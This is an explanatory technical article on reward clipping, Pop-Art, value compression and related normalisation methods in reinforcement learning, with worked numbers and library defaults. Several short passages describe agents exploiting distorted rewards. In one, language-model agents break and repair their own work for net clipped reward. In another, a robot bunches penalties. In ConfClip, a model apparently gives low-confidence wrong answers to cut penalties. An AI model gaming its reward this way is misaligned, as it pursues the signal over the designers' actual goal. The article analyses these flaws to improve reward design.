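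Rescaling alone causes a new problem, because every change in μ and σ changes the value that each network output represents. Suppose μ is 10 and σ is 20, so an output of 0.5 means a value of 20 points. Then a target of 100 arrives, and β is 0.1. The mean rises to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 19. The mean square rises from 500 to 1,450, so σ becomes √(1,450 − 19²) = 33. The same output of 0.5 now means 19 + 33 × 0.5 = 35.5 points. Values shift for every state, including states unrelated to the new target.

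Pop-Art prevents this by correcting the network's last layer. If that layer computes its output as w × x + b, where x comes from the layers below, the correction is:

new w = w × σ / new σ

new b = (σb + μ − new μ) / new σ

The table shows one complete update, with x = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1. Only the last layer learns, to keep the example simple.

| Stage | μ | σ | w | b | Output | Value in points |
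|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the target arrives | 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 20 |
| After updating μ and σ | 19 | 33 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 35.5 |
| After correcting the last layer | 19 | 33 | 0.303 | −0.273 | 0.030 | 20 |
| After learning from the target | 19 | 33 | 0.545 | −0.030 | 0.515 | 36 |

In the last step, the normalised target is (100 − 19)/33 = 2.45 and the error is 2.42, so the update adds 0.242 to both w and b. This moves the value from 20 to 36 points, toward the target of 100.

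An ordinary network with the same predictions would also move from 20 to 36, because its last layer would have larger weights and a larger error. But the layers below receive the error multiplied by w, and that product is 0.73 with Pop-Art and 800 in the ordinary network, a ratio of 33². Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that, for plain gradient descent, Pop-Art is equivalent to training an ordinary network while dividing the updates to its lower layers by σ². This division stops those updates from growing with the square of the reward scale, which is what makes large rewards so disruptive.

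Pop-Art also limits the size of any single normalised target. When it updates its statistics with step size β, a target Y and an old mean μ, the new variance is at least β(1 − β)(Y − μ)², and the distance from Y to the new mean is (1 − β)(Y − μ). The normalised target, which is this distance divided by the new standard deviation, therefore lies between −√((1 − β)/β) and √((1 − β)/β). With β = 0.1 the limit is 3. With β = 0.0001, the value used on Atari, it is just under 100, even if a reward of a million arrives after a long run of zeros. The limit holds only if the program updates the statistics before the network learns from the target. A normalised target of 100 can still cause problems, because it is about a hundred times the usual size.

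Van Hasselt and colleagues tested rescaling with and without the correction to the last layer in their experiment on converting binary numbers. Without it, the network made large errors after each rare example of 65,535, because the change in statistics had disturbed its predictions for ordinary numbers. The correction raised the best β from 0.0001 to about 0.3, so the statistics could adapt to a rare large target almost immediately.

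### Why normalising targets leaves the objective alone

With Pop-Art, the program still calculates each target from the raw reward and the next state's value in points, then normalises it. Multiplying the normalised predictions by a positive σ and adding μ never changes which action has the highest value, so the agent chooses the same action whether or not the predictions are normalised.

The conversion also preserves averages. If an action leads to a return of 0 or 250 with equal probability, a network trained on squared errors learns the average of the two normalised targets, which converts back to 125 points, the true average.

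Subtracting a constant from every reward can favour shorter episodes, because the subtractions add up over an episode. Subtracting μ from every target doesn't add up this way, because the program adds μ back before it uses a prediction in the next target.

Rewards can be normalised by multiplying them all by a positive number and adding a constant. *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming* (2026) proves that this leaves the policy update the same for an agent trained both to maximise value and to imitate recorded actions, provided the task never ends.

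The method divides by the average distance between the action values and the state's value. Suppose two actions are worth 9 and 11 and the state is worth 10. With γ = 0.99, adding 1 to every reward raises all three values by 100, so the average distance stays at 1. The average size of the action values rises from 10 to 110, so dividing by that instead would make the reward count for an eleventh as much relative to imitation.

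*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) gives a similar result for agents that adjust their policies directly and standardise their returns. Its proof assumes that shifting every reward by a constant adds the same total to every return. That is true only if all the returns cover the same number of steps, so the result doesn't cover reward shifts in games that can end early.

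### One network for 57 games

Differences in reward size do more harm when one network learns many games at once, because the games with the largest returns dominate its updates. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* studied this with IMPALA, an actor-critic agent that learns from many games running in parallel. Each game had its own μ, σ and value output, but all the games shared one policy, which had to identify the game from the screen.

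The table gives the median human-normalised score of a single trained agent over the 57 Atari games.

| Agent | Trained on clipped rewards | Trained on raw rewards |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| IMPALA with Pop-Art | 110.7% | 107.0% |

Without Pop-Art, the agent learned nothing in at least half the games once clipping was removed. With Pop-Art, removing clipping lowered the score by less than 4 percentage points, although the paper's text gives the score without clipping as 101%, which would make the drop about 10 points.

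Pop-Art nearly doubled the score even when rewards were clipped. Clipped rewards still differ in frequency, so a game with frequent small rewards can dominate training over one with rare rewards. During training on raw rewards, Pop-Art's running mean of returns rose above 2,500 in Crazy Climber and never exceeded 15 in Bowling.

The researchers also tested IMPALA with a separate value output for each game but no normalisation. This version did slightly worse than ordinary IMPALA, so the extra outputs don't explain the gain. Pop-Art also raised the average training score from 60.6% to 73.5% on 30 tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional environments.

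Pop-Art doesn't change the ranking of policies within a game, but it does change how much each game counts in training a shared network. If the network can't play every game well, dividing each game's returns by that game's own σ affects which ones it plays badly. An agent that maximised the sum of raw scores would prioritise Crazy Climber far above Bowling. Designers rarely want that, and evaluation by human-normalised scores doesn't favour it either.

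A designer can also scale each game's rewards by a fixed factor. *ARROW* (2026) trains one agent on several Atari games and multiplies their rewards by factors from 0.001 for Crazy Climber to 1 for Boxing. Without these factors, the agent learned the games with smaller rewards poorly. Fixed factors are simpler than Pop-Art and also preserve the ranking of policies within each game. But the researchers based them on the results of agents trained on each game separately, and a designer facing an unknown task would have no such results.

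### Taking the logarithm of each reward

Compressing rewards with a logarithm keeps some of the information that clipping removes. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, introduced DQfD, a version of DQN that also learns from recordings of a human player. They found that the human often outscored DQN because DQN's rewards were clipped. In Private Eye, for example, DQN has no reason to prefer an action that earns 25,000 points to one that earns 10. They therefore replaced each reward r with

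sign(r) × log(1 + |r|)

Replacing each reward r with ln(1 + r) turns a reward of 10 into 2.40 and a reward of 25,000 into 10.13. The larger reward is then worth about four times as much as the smaller one, which is closer to the true ratio of 2,500 than the ratio of 1 under clipping, but still far below it. Five rewards of 10 add up to 11.99, so the agent would prefer those 50 points to the 25,000.

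The logarithm also makes the return depend on how a game divides up its points. A single reward of 100 becomes 4.62, while ten rewards of 10 become 23.98 in total. In Bowling, if the game holds back points until a turn ends with a pin standing, ten turns of nine pins bring a logarithmic return of 23.0, and ten turns of one pin bring 6.9. This gives the agent a reason to knock down nine pins instead of one, which clipping didn't. But a perfect game brings one reward of 300, which becomes only 5.7, so it still ranks below hitting a single pin in every turn.

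In the results that Pohlen and colleagues collected, DQfD averaged 97 points in Bowling, or almost ten pins per turn. This fits the calculation, although the human recordings also influenced how the agent played.

Logarithmic rewards also partly improve how an agent values gambles. The agent values a 1% chance of 1,000 at a tenth of a sure reward of 1, which is still far too low but closer than the hundredth it would be under clipping. It refuses a 60% chance of gaining 1 with a 40% chance of losing 100, which the clipped agent accepts. But it still accepts a 99% chance of gaining 1 with a 1% chance of losing 1,000.

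DQfD scored 40,908 in Private Eye, compared with 15,807 for the best earlier agent. The human recordings may account for much of this gain, because the game's rewards are hard to find. Hester and colleagues did not test DQfD with clipped rewards.

### Compressing values instead of rewards

Pohlen and colleagues left the rewards alone and compressed the action values. Their agent, Ape-X DQfD, uses the squashing function

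h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z

The network stores h of each action value. To make a target, the program converts the stored value of the next state back into points with the inverse function h⁻¹, multiplies by γ, adds the raw reward and compresses the result:

target = h(r + γ h⁻¹(max Q(s′, a′)))

This rule is called the transformed Bellman operator. Suppose the best next action has a stored value of 10.05, which corresponds to 100 points. With a reward of 10 and γ = 0.99, the value in points is 10 + 0.99 × 100 = 109, and the network's target is h(109) = 10.58.

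Most of the compression comes from the square root. The small term 0.01z limits how steep the inverse can become. Without it, a small error in a large stored value could become a much larger error in points.

The table compares h with the two methods that change rewards.

| Raw amount | Clipping | Logarithm | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.40 | 2.42 |
| 200 | 1 | 5.30 | 15.18 |
| 1,600 | 1 | 7.38 | 55.01 |

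The program applies h to values, not to rewards, so the last column shows how the network would store returns of 10, 200 and 1,600. Without discounting, 160 rewards of 10 and a single reward of 1,600 both give a return of 1,600, which the network stores as 55.01. If a designer applied h to the rewards instead, 23 rewards of 10 would add up to 55.6, more than the 55.01 for a single reward of 1,600.

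In a deterministic environment, where each action in each state always has the same result, the transformed operator preserves the best policy. The program undoes the compression before it adds rewards, so the stored values converge to exactly h applied to the true values. Because h is strictly increasing, the action with the highest stored value also has the highest true value.

### Where compressed values go wrong

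The argument fails when chance affects the outcome, because the network then averages compressed numbers. Suppose an agent can choose between a guaranteed return of 100 and an even chance of 0 or 250. The gamble averages 125, but the network learns a value of (0 + 17.34)/2 = 8.67 for it, which corresponds to a return of only about 78. The guaranteed return is stored as h(100) = 10.05, so the agent chooses it despite its lower mean.

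The function h grows more slowly as returns get larger, so it makes the agent too cautious about gains and too willing to gamble to avoid losses. Given a choice between a certain loss of 100 and an even chance of losing 0 or 250, the agent gambles, although the gamble loses 125 on average.

How much this matters depends on the environment. The Atari emulator is deterministic unless researchers add randomness, for example by sometimes repeating the previous action. Even then, the distortion is usually milder than with clipping. For the 1% chance of 1,000, h gives an average of 0.41, compared with 0.42 for a sure reward of 1, so the agent still wrongly prefers the sure reward, but only by a small margin.

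Random outcomes also weaken the guarantee that learning will converge. Pohlen and colleagues proved convergence in random environments only for small discount factors. The slope of h is at most 0.51 and that of its inverse at most 100, so in the worst case an error in the next state's stored value is multiplied by 51γ in the target. The proof needs this factor to be below 1, which requires γ to be below about 0.02, but the agent used 0.999. For deterministic environments, they proved convergence for any discount factor below 1, but only with exact values, not a neural network's approximations.

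The agent learned well in practice. To keep training stable at γ = 0.999, it also minimized a loss that discouraged updates from changing the next state's value. Without this loss, performance often collapsed. Replacing the transformed operator with the ordinary one while keeping the loss left training stable but made scores on six test games significantly worse.

A logarithm compresses large values more strongly than h, but the slope of its inverse has no upper limit, so the convergence proof doesn't apply for any useful discount factor. Dann and Thangarajah describe an agent from 2019 that learned logarithmic values and, with γ = 0.96, performed about as well as DQN. It did much worse with γ = 0.99, and it still clipped its rewards.

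### Pop-Art against the transformed operator

Pohlen and colleagues also replaced the transformed operator in Ape-X DQfD with Pop-Art. The agent learned some games but did significantly worse overall. They suggest that the expert recordings may have been the cause. A quarter of each training batch came from the recordings, so the network trained on highly rewarding states from the start. Updates made before Pop-Art's running statistics had adapted could have badly damaged the network's weights.

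This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it directly. Pop-Art's bound on normalised targets should have limited the damage if the program updated the statistics first, although even a target of 100 can cause a harmful update. The researchers also designed the rest of the system around the transformed operator. The result is therefore good evidence that Pop-Art was a poor fit for this agent, but weaker evidence that compressing values is better in general.

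The transformed operator got better scores than Pop-Art even though, unlike Pop-Art, it doesn't preserve the objective in random environments. Many later agents also used the transformed operator, and by 2021, according to Dann and Thangarajah, it had become the dominant way to learn from unclipped rewards on Atari.

### When rewards grow as the agent improves

Both methods can work poorly if rewards grow within a single task. Dann and Thangarajah built two games to show this. Ponglantis begins as Pong. Once the player has scored 10 points, it switches to Atlantis, a shooting game with rewards about 1,000 times larger. In Exponential Pong, each reward is multiplied by 2ⁿ, where n is the player's current score.

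Pop-Art never made real progress beyond the Pong phase of Ponglantis. Once the agent reached Atlantis, σ rose sharply, and dividing by it made the Pong rewards so small that they had almost no effect on the network. The agent then forgot how to play Pong, which it had to win before reaching Atlantis. An agent with the transformed operator eventually made some progress in Atlantis, but both agents essentially failed at Exponential Pong.

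When the researchers made the Atlantis rewards 100 times smaller, Pop-Art learned reliably. It also improved steadily when they reversed the order of the games, so the difficulty came from large rewards arriving late, not just from the mixture of sizes. Pop-Art's objective was correct throughout, but a few large errors outweighed all the others.

Spectral DQN, their alternative, divides each reward among buckets of width 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A reward of 6.5 fills the first two buckets completely and 87.5% of the third, so its parts are 1, 1 and 0.875. Multiplying each part by the width of its bucket recovers the reward:

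1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 4 × 0.875 = 6.5

The network learns a separate value for each bucket from parts of the reward that always lie between −1 and 1. To choose an action, the program multiplies each value by its bucket's width and adds the results. The total is the ordinary action value, even when outcomes are random, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Spectral DQN therefore keeps the original objective as long as no reward exceeds the total width of the buckets, which is about 2.1 million with 21 buckets.

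Splitting the reward lets the designer choose how much each bucket counts in training. Dann and Thangarajah gave the buckets roughly equal influence, and the agent learned to beat its opponent comfortably in Exponential Pong. When they weighted the errors by bucket width instead, the large rewards dominated again and the agent did worse than one using the transformed operator. On six ordinary Atari games, Spectral DQN did clearly better than both alternatives in three, including Bowling, but did worse than the transformed operator in Centipede.

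### Scaling the error instead of the target

Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, proposed a simpler method that leaves both rewards and targets in points. It divides each temporal-difference error by a number σ, calculated from everything the agent has experienced so far:

σ² = variance of rewards + variance of γ × average squared return

The discount factor γ varies in this formula because it counts as 0 on the last step of an episode, when no future rewards remain. If episodes last 100 steps and γ is 0.99 on all earlier steps, its variance is about 0.0097. If the rewards also have a variance of 1 and the average squared return is 400, σ² is 1 + 0.0097 × 400 = 4.88, and σ is about 2.2. Dividing by σ reduces an error of 11 points to about 5.

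Dividing all errors by the same positive number doesn't change the point at which they average to zero, so this method also keeps the objective. σ changes slowly because it uses the whole history. In Asterix, the score counter resets to zero when it reaches a million, which gives the agent a reward of −1,000,000. Pop-Art's scale jumped after these resets and the agent's performance repeatedly collapsed, while training with return-based scaling remained stable.

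On 57 Atari games, return-based scaling made no meaningful difference to an agent with a single value estimate. Schaul and colleagues think this is mainly because the agent's optimiser, Adam, already adjusted for the size of the gradients. The single-estimate agent trained on clipped rewards had a clearly higher mean score than those trained on raw rewards. These results come from one training run per game.

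The benefit was large for an agent with ten value estimates, one for each pairing of five discount factors with clipped or raw rewards. The errors of the ten estimates differed greatly in size, and scaling each set separately stopped the largest from dominating the shared network. In each episode, the agent followed the estimate that seemed most likely to produce a high raw score, so it could pursue clipped rewards in games where this worked well and raw rewards in the others. The researchers attribute a good part of the improvement to this choice. Clipping here helps the agent find a good policy, but the agent still chooses between policies by their raw scores.

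In some tasks, the average reward is also far from zero. In Skiing, the agent receives a large negative reward at every step, and a network that starts with predictions near zero can take 500 million frames to learn the average value. Starting the network's predictions at the average return made learning faster, and the agent passed human level in under 2 billion frames, compared with 78 billion for Agent57, an earlier system.

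*K-Score* (2026) replaces the running mean and standard deviation usually used to normalise returns with a Kalman filter, a method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements. The filter is meant to track returns more accurately as the policy changes. Like other forms of normalisation, it preserves the ranking of actions only if the program applies the same shift and positive scale to all the returns it compares.

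*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) measures how well learning rules work at different reward scales by multiplying every reward in MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games, by a constant. It counts a scale as usable if the agent keeps at least 80% of its reward rate with the original rewards. Multiplying the rewards doesn't change which policy is best, so any drop means the agent learned less well.

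### Predicting the whole range of returns

DreamerV3 strongly compresses returns but still estimates their average correctly. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) used it with the same settings on more than 150 tasks, from Atari games to robot control. The agent learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on experience generated by that model.

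DreamerV3's symlog function has the same formula as the logarithm in DQfD. DQfD applies it to rewards before adding them up, which changes the objective. DreamerV3 uses it to space out a list of possible returns, called bins, which are close together near zero and increasingly far apart for large returns. The network predicts a probability for each bin.

A return usually falls between two bins, so the program uses two-hot encoding to divide it between them. If the nearest bins are 90 and 110, a return of 95 puts 75% of the weight on 90 and 25% on 110, which averages to 95. The size of each update depends on the probabilities, not the returns, so a return of a million causes no larger an update than a return of 1.

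The program calculates a value by multiplying each bin's position in points by its probability and adding the results. If the outcome is equally likely to be 0 or 250 points, the network learns to put half the probability at 0 and half around 250, and the value is 125.

The first version of DreamerV3, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), averaged the bins on the logarithmic scale and then converted the average back into points. For the same gamble, this gives a value of only 14.8. The later version averages the bins in points instead, which removes the error.

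The table shows the value each method would assign to each of the two options after learning them perfectly, in the units that method uses to compare actions.

| Method | A sure 100 | Even chance of 0 or 250 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-Art | 100 | 125 | Gamble |
| Return-based scaling | 100 | 125 | Gamble |
| Spectral DQN | 100 | 125 | Gamble |
| DreamerV3, 2025 version | 100 | 125 | Gamble |
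| DreamerV3, first version | 100 | 14.8 | Sure 100 |
| Transformed Bellman operator | 10.05 | 8.67 | Sure 100 |
| Logarithm of each reward | 4.62 | 2.76 | Sure 100 |
| Clipped rewards | 1 | 0.5 | Sure 100 |

DreamerV3 also divides large returns by their typical range, to keep them in balance with a small bonus that its policy receives for choosing actions at random. The bonus encourages exploration and has the same weight in every task, so it would hardly matter if returns were 1,000 times larger and could outweigh them if they were 1,000 times smaller. The division does not change how policies rank by return, but the agent maximises the return and the bonus together, so the scale affects how much return it will give up to keep its choices varied.

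## What happens when clipping is used outside Atari?

In many Atari games, counting rewards is a fair substitute for adding them up because of how those games score. Most steps bring no reward, so a reward marks a definite event such as hitting an enemy. Scores change by whole numbers, so clipping never turns a tiny gain into a large one. Most rewards are positive, so clipping hides few heavy losses. Players who score often also tend to finish with high totals. Few tasks outside games have all of these features, and clipping causes a different problem depending on which one is missing.

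### Dense fractional rewards

Robot and control tasks often give a reward at every step, and its size shows how well the agent is doing. Suppose a robot earns 0.9 per step when it walks well and 0.1 when it barely stays upright. With γ = 0.99, walking well forever has a discounted return of 90, and barely staying upright has a return of 10. Sign clipping turns both rewards into 1, so both policies have a return of 100 and the agent can't learn from the rewards which is better. Hard clipping at −1 and 1 leaves these rewards unchanged, so it does no harm but also does nothing to control the scale of the learning targets.

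Sign clipping is just as harmful when every reward is negative, as when an agent is penalized for the energy used to heat a building and heating always uses some energy. The agent then receives −1 at every step, however much energy it uses. All policies earn the same clipped return if the task never ends. If the agent can end the episode, it will do so as soon as possible, however much energy that takes.

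### A test on 28 control tasks

*On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* tested how well the usual Atari settings transfer to the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated physical control tasks. It compared two actor-critic agents on 28 of these tasks. One kept the Atari settings, including clipped rewards, a fixed discount factor and a fixed number of action repeats. The other used Pop-Art instead of clipping and learned its own discount factor and action repeats. The researchers adapted both networks to the new inputs and actions but did not retune either agent, and they trained each agent eight times per task.

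The adaptive agent did much better on average. It did at least as well as the other agent in all ten tasks where the two differed most. It also had a higher average than an A3C agent that other researchers had tuned for these tasks, although A3C did better on a few of them.

The result is good evidence that the Atari settings transfer poorly as a set, but it provides little evidence about clipping, because rewards in the Control Suite lie between 0 and 1 and hard clipping at −1 and 1 leaves them unchanged. The adaptive agent's advantage could have come from its discount factor, its action repeats or Pop-Art's rescaling of returns.

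Clipping could have had an effect if the program added up the rewards from a repeated action before clipping them, as the Atari code in Stable-Baselines3 does. Four rewards of 0.3 add up to 1.2 and four of 0.9 add up to 3.6, and clipping would turn both totals into 1. Even then, the experiment could not separate the effect of clipping from the effects of the other settings.

### Rare large penalties

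In trading or driving, the most important event may be a rare disaster. *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (Saidd, 2026) describes a currency-trading agent whose reward has 11 parts. Forced liquidation, in which the broker closes every position because the account has lost too much, has a weight of 2, compared with 1 for profit.

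Suppose a good hour gives a reward of 0.001 and a liquidation gives a reward of −2. Under the raw rewards, a liquidation cancels out 2,000 good hours. Hard clipping at −1 and 1 reduces this to 1,000, which is still a strong deterrent. Under sign clipping, a liquidation cancels out only one good hour.

Saidd adds up the 11 parts of the reward and applies hard clipping to the total. It clips rather than dividing rewards by running statistics because those statistics would keep changing the objective during training. The program records the raw reward, the clipped reward and whether they differ, so a designer can count how often clipping takes effect. But the reward experiments switch parts of the reward on and off while keeping the clipping, so they don't show what clipping contributes. Each result also comes from one training run and measures performance on the training data.

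Designers outside Atari often choose much wider bounds than −1 and 1. *Dynamic Lookahead Distance via Reinforcement Learning-Based Pure Pursuit for Autonomous Racing* (2026) trains an agent to choose how far ahead on the track a racing car should aim. Its reward combines speed, progress, smooth steering and a collision penalty, and the program clips the total to the range −20 to 50 to stabilise training. Bounds this wide can preserve most differences between ordinary steps. But a step can gain up to 50 and lose at most 20, so a collision penalty of 100 would count as only 20.

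Alsaqabi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, used bounds of −100 and 100 for a PPO agent that controls traffic lights at a simulated junction in Kuwait. For each green phase, the reward is

0.3 × cars that got through − 0.3 × queue per lane − 0.03 × seconds of waiting per lane

The upper bound hardly matters, because reaching it would require more than 333 cars to get through in a phase of at most 60 seconds. The lower bound could matter in a severe jam. If an average lane holds 30 cars that have each waited 110 seconds, the waiting term alone is −99. Once the total falls below −100, the agent's reward stops falling as the jam gets worse, although this is when good control is most valuable.

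Alsaqabi's agent reduced average delay by 46% compared with fixed signal timings and by 34% compared with a controller that responds to queues, so clipping did not prevent good performance. The experiments on the reward varied the weights of its three terms, so they don't show whether clipping helped.

A designer can also limit one part of the reward and leave the penalties alone. In *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), a driving agent earns rewards for progress over stretches of 3.2 seconds. Backward movement counts as zero progress, and forward progress is capped at the distance the speed limit allows. If the car collides or leaves the drivable area by more than half a metre, the whole stretch earns −5 instead. A light bump and a serious crash receive the same penalty, but both score well below a slow stretch of safe driving.

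### Rewards in money, energy or comfort

When a reward combines several goals, the relative sizes of its terms determine how much of one goal the agent will give up for another. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and cooling control, describes rewards that subtract a weighted energy cost and a weighted penalty for uncomfortable temperatures. The ratio of the two weights determines how much discomfort the agent will accept to save energy.

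Doubling both weights keeps this ratio, so it doesn't change which policy is best under the raw rewards. With clipping, it can change the best policy, because the reward exceeds the bound in more hours. During those hours, the agent gains nothing by making the building slightly more comfortable or using slightly less energy. The review also describes removing a requirement from the reward and enforcing it as a fixed limit on what the agent may do, which avoids weighing that requirement against other goals.

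Clipping can erase the difference between a small cost and a large one. *Operational Value of Multi-Horizon Load Forecasts for Energy Management* (2026) trains an agent to run a community's local power grid, with batteries, a generator and hydrogen storage. Its reward subtracts operating costs in Australian dollars and A$5 for each kilowatt-hour of demand that the grid fails to supply. If the agent is 10 kilowatt-hours short and can buy them for A$0.30 each, buying costs A$3 and leaving people without power costs A$50. The reward isn't clipped, so the agent should buy. If it were clipped at −1 and 1, both choices would earn −1.

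Sign clipping would be worse because it would penalize a small deviation in the battery's charge as much as a power cut. The same reward includes a penalty of 0.02 times the distance between the battery's charge and a reference level. If the battery is 10 percentage points from that level and nothing else affects the reward, the reward for that interval is −0.002, which sign clipping turns into −1.

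With hard clipping, even the currency unit matters. If the reward is measured in dollars, buying one kilowatt-hour gives −0.30, which clipping leaves unchanged, but if it is measured in cents, the same purchase gives −30, which is clipped to −1.

### Frequent rewards without progress

Outside games, an agent may collect many small rewards without getting closer to its goal. In *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models on tasks such as online shopping and household planning. They scored progress between 0 and 1 according to which of a task's requirements the agent had met. The reward for each step was the change in this score, which they clipped to between −0.3 and 0.3 in most experiments.

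One of their examples has four requirements, some of which depend on others. The table shows what happens when an agent meets all four requirements, then breaks one and restores it. The table is based on the assumption that a requirement loses about 63% of its value when a requirement it directly depends on is broken, and about 86% when the broken requirement is two links away.

| Step | Progress score | Raw reward | Clipped reward |
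|---|---|---|---|
| Break a requirement | 1 → 0.38 | −0.62 | −0.30 |
| Repair the mistake | 0.38 → 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Confirm the requirement again | 0.75 → 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total | | 0 | 0.25 |

When the agent damages and then repairs its own work, the raw rewards cancel, but it gains 0.25 from the clipped ones each time. The earlier example of a slide that takes the agent back to the start has the same fault. Chen and colleagues recognise that clipping can stop the rewards from cancelling and do not claim that their method preserves the best policy. Their agents also learn from a separate reward for completing the task, which makes such loops less attractive. The method raised success rates in household tasks by up to 10 percentage points, so the possible loop did not prevent useful learning.

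### Clipping at zero in robot training

Designers of walking robots often clip rewards on one side only. In *Shape Your Body* (2026), a robot earns up to 3 points per time step (before scaling by the length of the time step) for moving and turning at the requested speeds. Nineteen penalties subtract points for faults such as bouncing up and down or using too much power. The program adds up these terms and replaces any negative total with zero.

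A floor of zero on each step's reward can stop an agent from learning to end the episode early. If most steps have negative rewards and a fall ends the episode, a robot may get a higher return by falling at once than by trying to walk. With the floor, staying upright can never lower the robot's return.

Raising negative totals to zero also means that the robot's reward doesn't change when a bad step improves but its total stays negative. Suppose the robot earns 1.5 for its movement and loses 5 in penalties, for a total of −3.5. If it reduces the penalties to 2, the total rises to −0.5, but it receives zero both times. *Shape Your Body* reduces this problem by multiplying the penalties by a coefficient between 0 and 1 that can change during training. After clipping, it also adds a small bonus for staying alive, so the robot is still rewarded for staying upright when the rest of its reward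 is zero.

A floor on each step's reward can also make it worthwhile to bunch penalties. Suppose the floor is zero, and a robot earns 1 on each of ten steps but must take 10 points of penalties over those steps. If it spreads the penalties evenly, each step earns zero. If it takes them all in one violent movement, clipping raises that step's reward from -9 to zero, and the other nine steps earn 1 each. The raw total is zero in both cases, but the clipped total is 9 points higher with the violent movement.

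### Comparisons of clipped and unclipped rewards

Few studies outside games train the same agent with and without clipping. *Adaptive and Regime-Aware RL for Portfolio Optimization* (Raj, 2025) did so for a PPO agent that divides money among assets such as shares, bonds and gold. The standard version clips rewards to between −3% and 3%. Every 25 steps, the simulation imposes a random loss of 5% to imitate a market shock. Raj trained each version five times.

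The table gives the Sharpe ratio, which measures average return relative to volatility, and the portfolio's largest fall in value from a peak.

| Portfolio | Sharpe ratio | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with clipping | 1.07 | 73% |
| PPO without clipping | 0.83 | 69% |
| Equal amounts of every asset | 0.42 | 29% |

Raj concludes that clipping makes the agent more stable. But the largest fall was 4 percentage points worse with clipping. One would expect this if the agent learned to treat a 5% loss as a 3% loss, though the difference is too small to establish that it did. Clipping may also have affected ordinary steps, because the data are annual returns and shares often gain or lose more than 3% in a year.

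The simulation is a poor guide to real markets. The clipped agent's reported final value is about 1.1 trillion, compared with 43 for a portfolio holding equal amounts of every asset. Raj cautions that the Sharpe ratios may be too optimistic because they come from simplified simulations that include reward clipping. If they were calculated from clipped returns, clipping would have raised them simply by making returns look less volatile.

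In robotics, *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) compared capped and uncapped speed penalties on two tasks, with five training runs each. It found that capping the penalty restored much of the performance where the uncapped penalty failed.

Comparisons are easier to find for language models. *LongR* (2026) trains a model to reason over long texts with a reward that has a maximum of 1 but no minimum. Clipping the reward at −1 raised the overall score on a set of long-text questions from 36.23% to 36.98%, with small gains in all five question categories. *ConfClip* (2025) weights rewards by the model's confidence in its answer. Without clipping, training collapsed and the model soon gave only wrong answers. *ConfClip* suggests that the model learned to reduce its penalties by giving wrong answers with low confidence. But clipping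 made no clear difference in the study of school mathematics problems described earlier, and *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls it a secondary design choice.

These results differ partly because the extreme rewards have different causes. In *LongR*, a very negative reward can come from the formula used to calculate it, so clipping it may lose little. A 5% portfolio loss is real, and an agent that learns to treat it as 3% underestimates how much money was lost.

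### Clipping built into general-purpose tools

A developer can clip rewards without meaning to. Many developers might use VecNormalize, a component of Stable-Baselines3, to put observations and rewards on a standard scale. Reward scaling is on by default. VecNormalize keeps a running discounted sum of the rewards, divides each new reward by the standard deviation of that sum, and then clips the result to between −10 and 10.

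The clipping bounds rarely affect dense rewards of similar size. If each reward is 1 or −1 at random and γ is 0.99, the running sum has a standard deviation of about 7.1. A single reward would have to exceed 71 for clipping to change it.

Clipping affects a rare large penalty differently. Suppose a robot receives the same random rewards but also loses 1,000 points when it crashes, which ends the episode. The table shows the crash penalty after clipping, converted back to the original units.

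| Average steps between crashes | Standard deviation | Effective cost of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 45 | 450 |
| 5,000 | 16 | 160 |
| 50,000 | 8.4 | 84 |

Rarer crashes raise the standard deviation less, so clipping removes more of the penalty. A robot that crashes once in 50,000 steps learns from less than a tenth of the intended penalty. If the crash does not end the episode, the penalty stays in the running sum for many steps and raises the standard deviation further. In the last row, the standard deviation would then be about 32 and the effective penalty about 325.

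Clipping can also take effect early in a task with rare rewards. If the first reward arrives after about 400 steps of zeros, dividing it by the standard deviation gives about 20 regardless of the reward's size, and the program clips this to 10.

The developer may not notice any of this, because the code clips rewards without warning. Stable-Baselines3 provides a function that converts scaled rewards back to the original units, but it only multiplies by the standard deviation and doesn't undo the clipping. In the last row of the table, it would return −84 instead of −1,000. Another function, `get_original_reward`, returns the raw reward from the latest step. The developer can also raise the limit with the setting `clip_reward`. The library's Atari code has a setting with the same name, but that one turns sign clipping on or off.

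RLlib, the reinforcement learning library of the open-source Ray project, applies sign clipping to Atari games by default and no clipping elsewhere, according to Ray's *Algorithm Configuration API*. Setting `clip_rewards` to `True` applies sign clipping to any task, and setting it to 1.0 applies hard clipping at −1 and 1. A developer who chose `True` to limit extreme rewards in a driving task would also erase all differences in reward size.

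Some robot-training tools have a built-in setting that replaces negative total rewards with zero. In LeggedGym-Ex's *legged robot config*, this setting is called `only_positive_rewards` and is on by default. A developer who adds a penalty may find that making it larger has no effect on steps where the total is already below zero. Accidental clipping is less likely with PyTorch's `RewardClipping`, because a developer has to add it and choose the limits.

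## When is a capped reward closer to the intended goal?

Capping a reward can bring the agent's objective closer to what the designer wants when extreme values come from a software fault, a badly scaled penalty or a mistake by a network that predicts rewards. It does harm when it hides a real difference between outcomes. To set a limit that corrects these errors, the designer has to know where the reward stops being informative. DQN instead used limits of −1 and 1 in every game to keep learning stable, whatever the points stood for.

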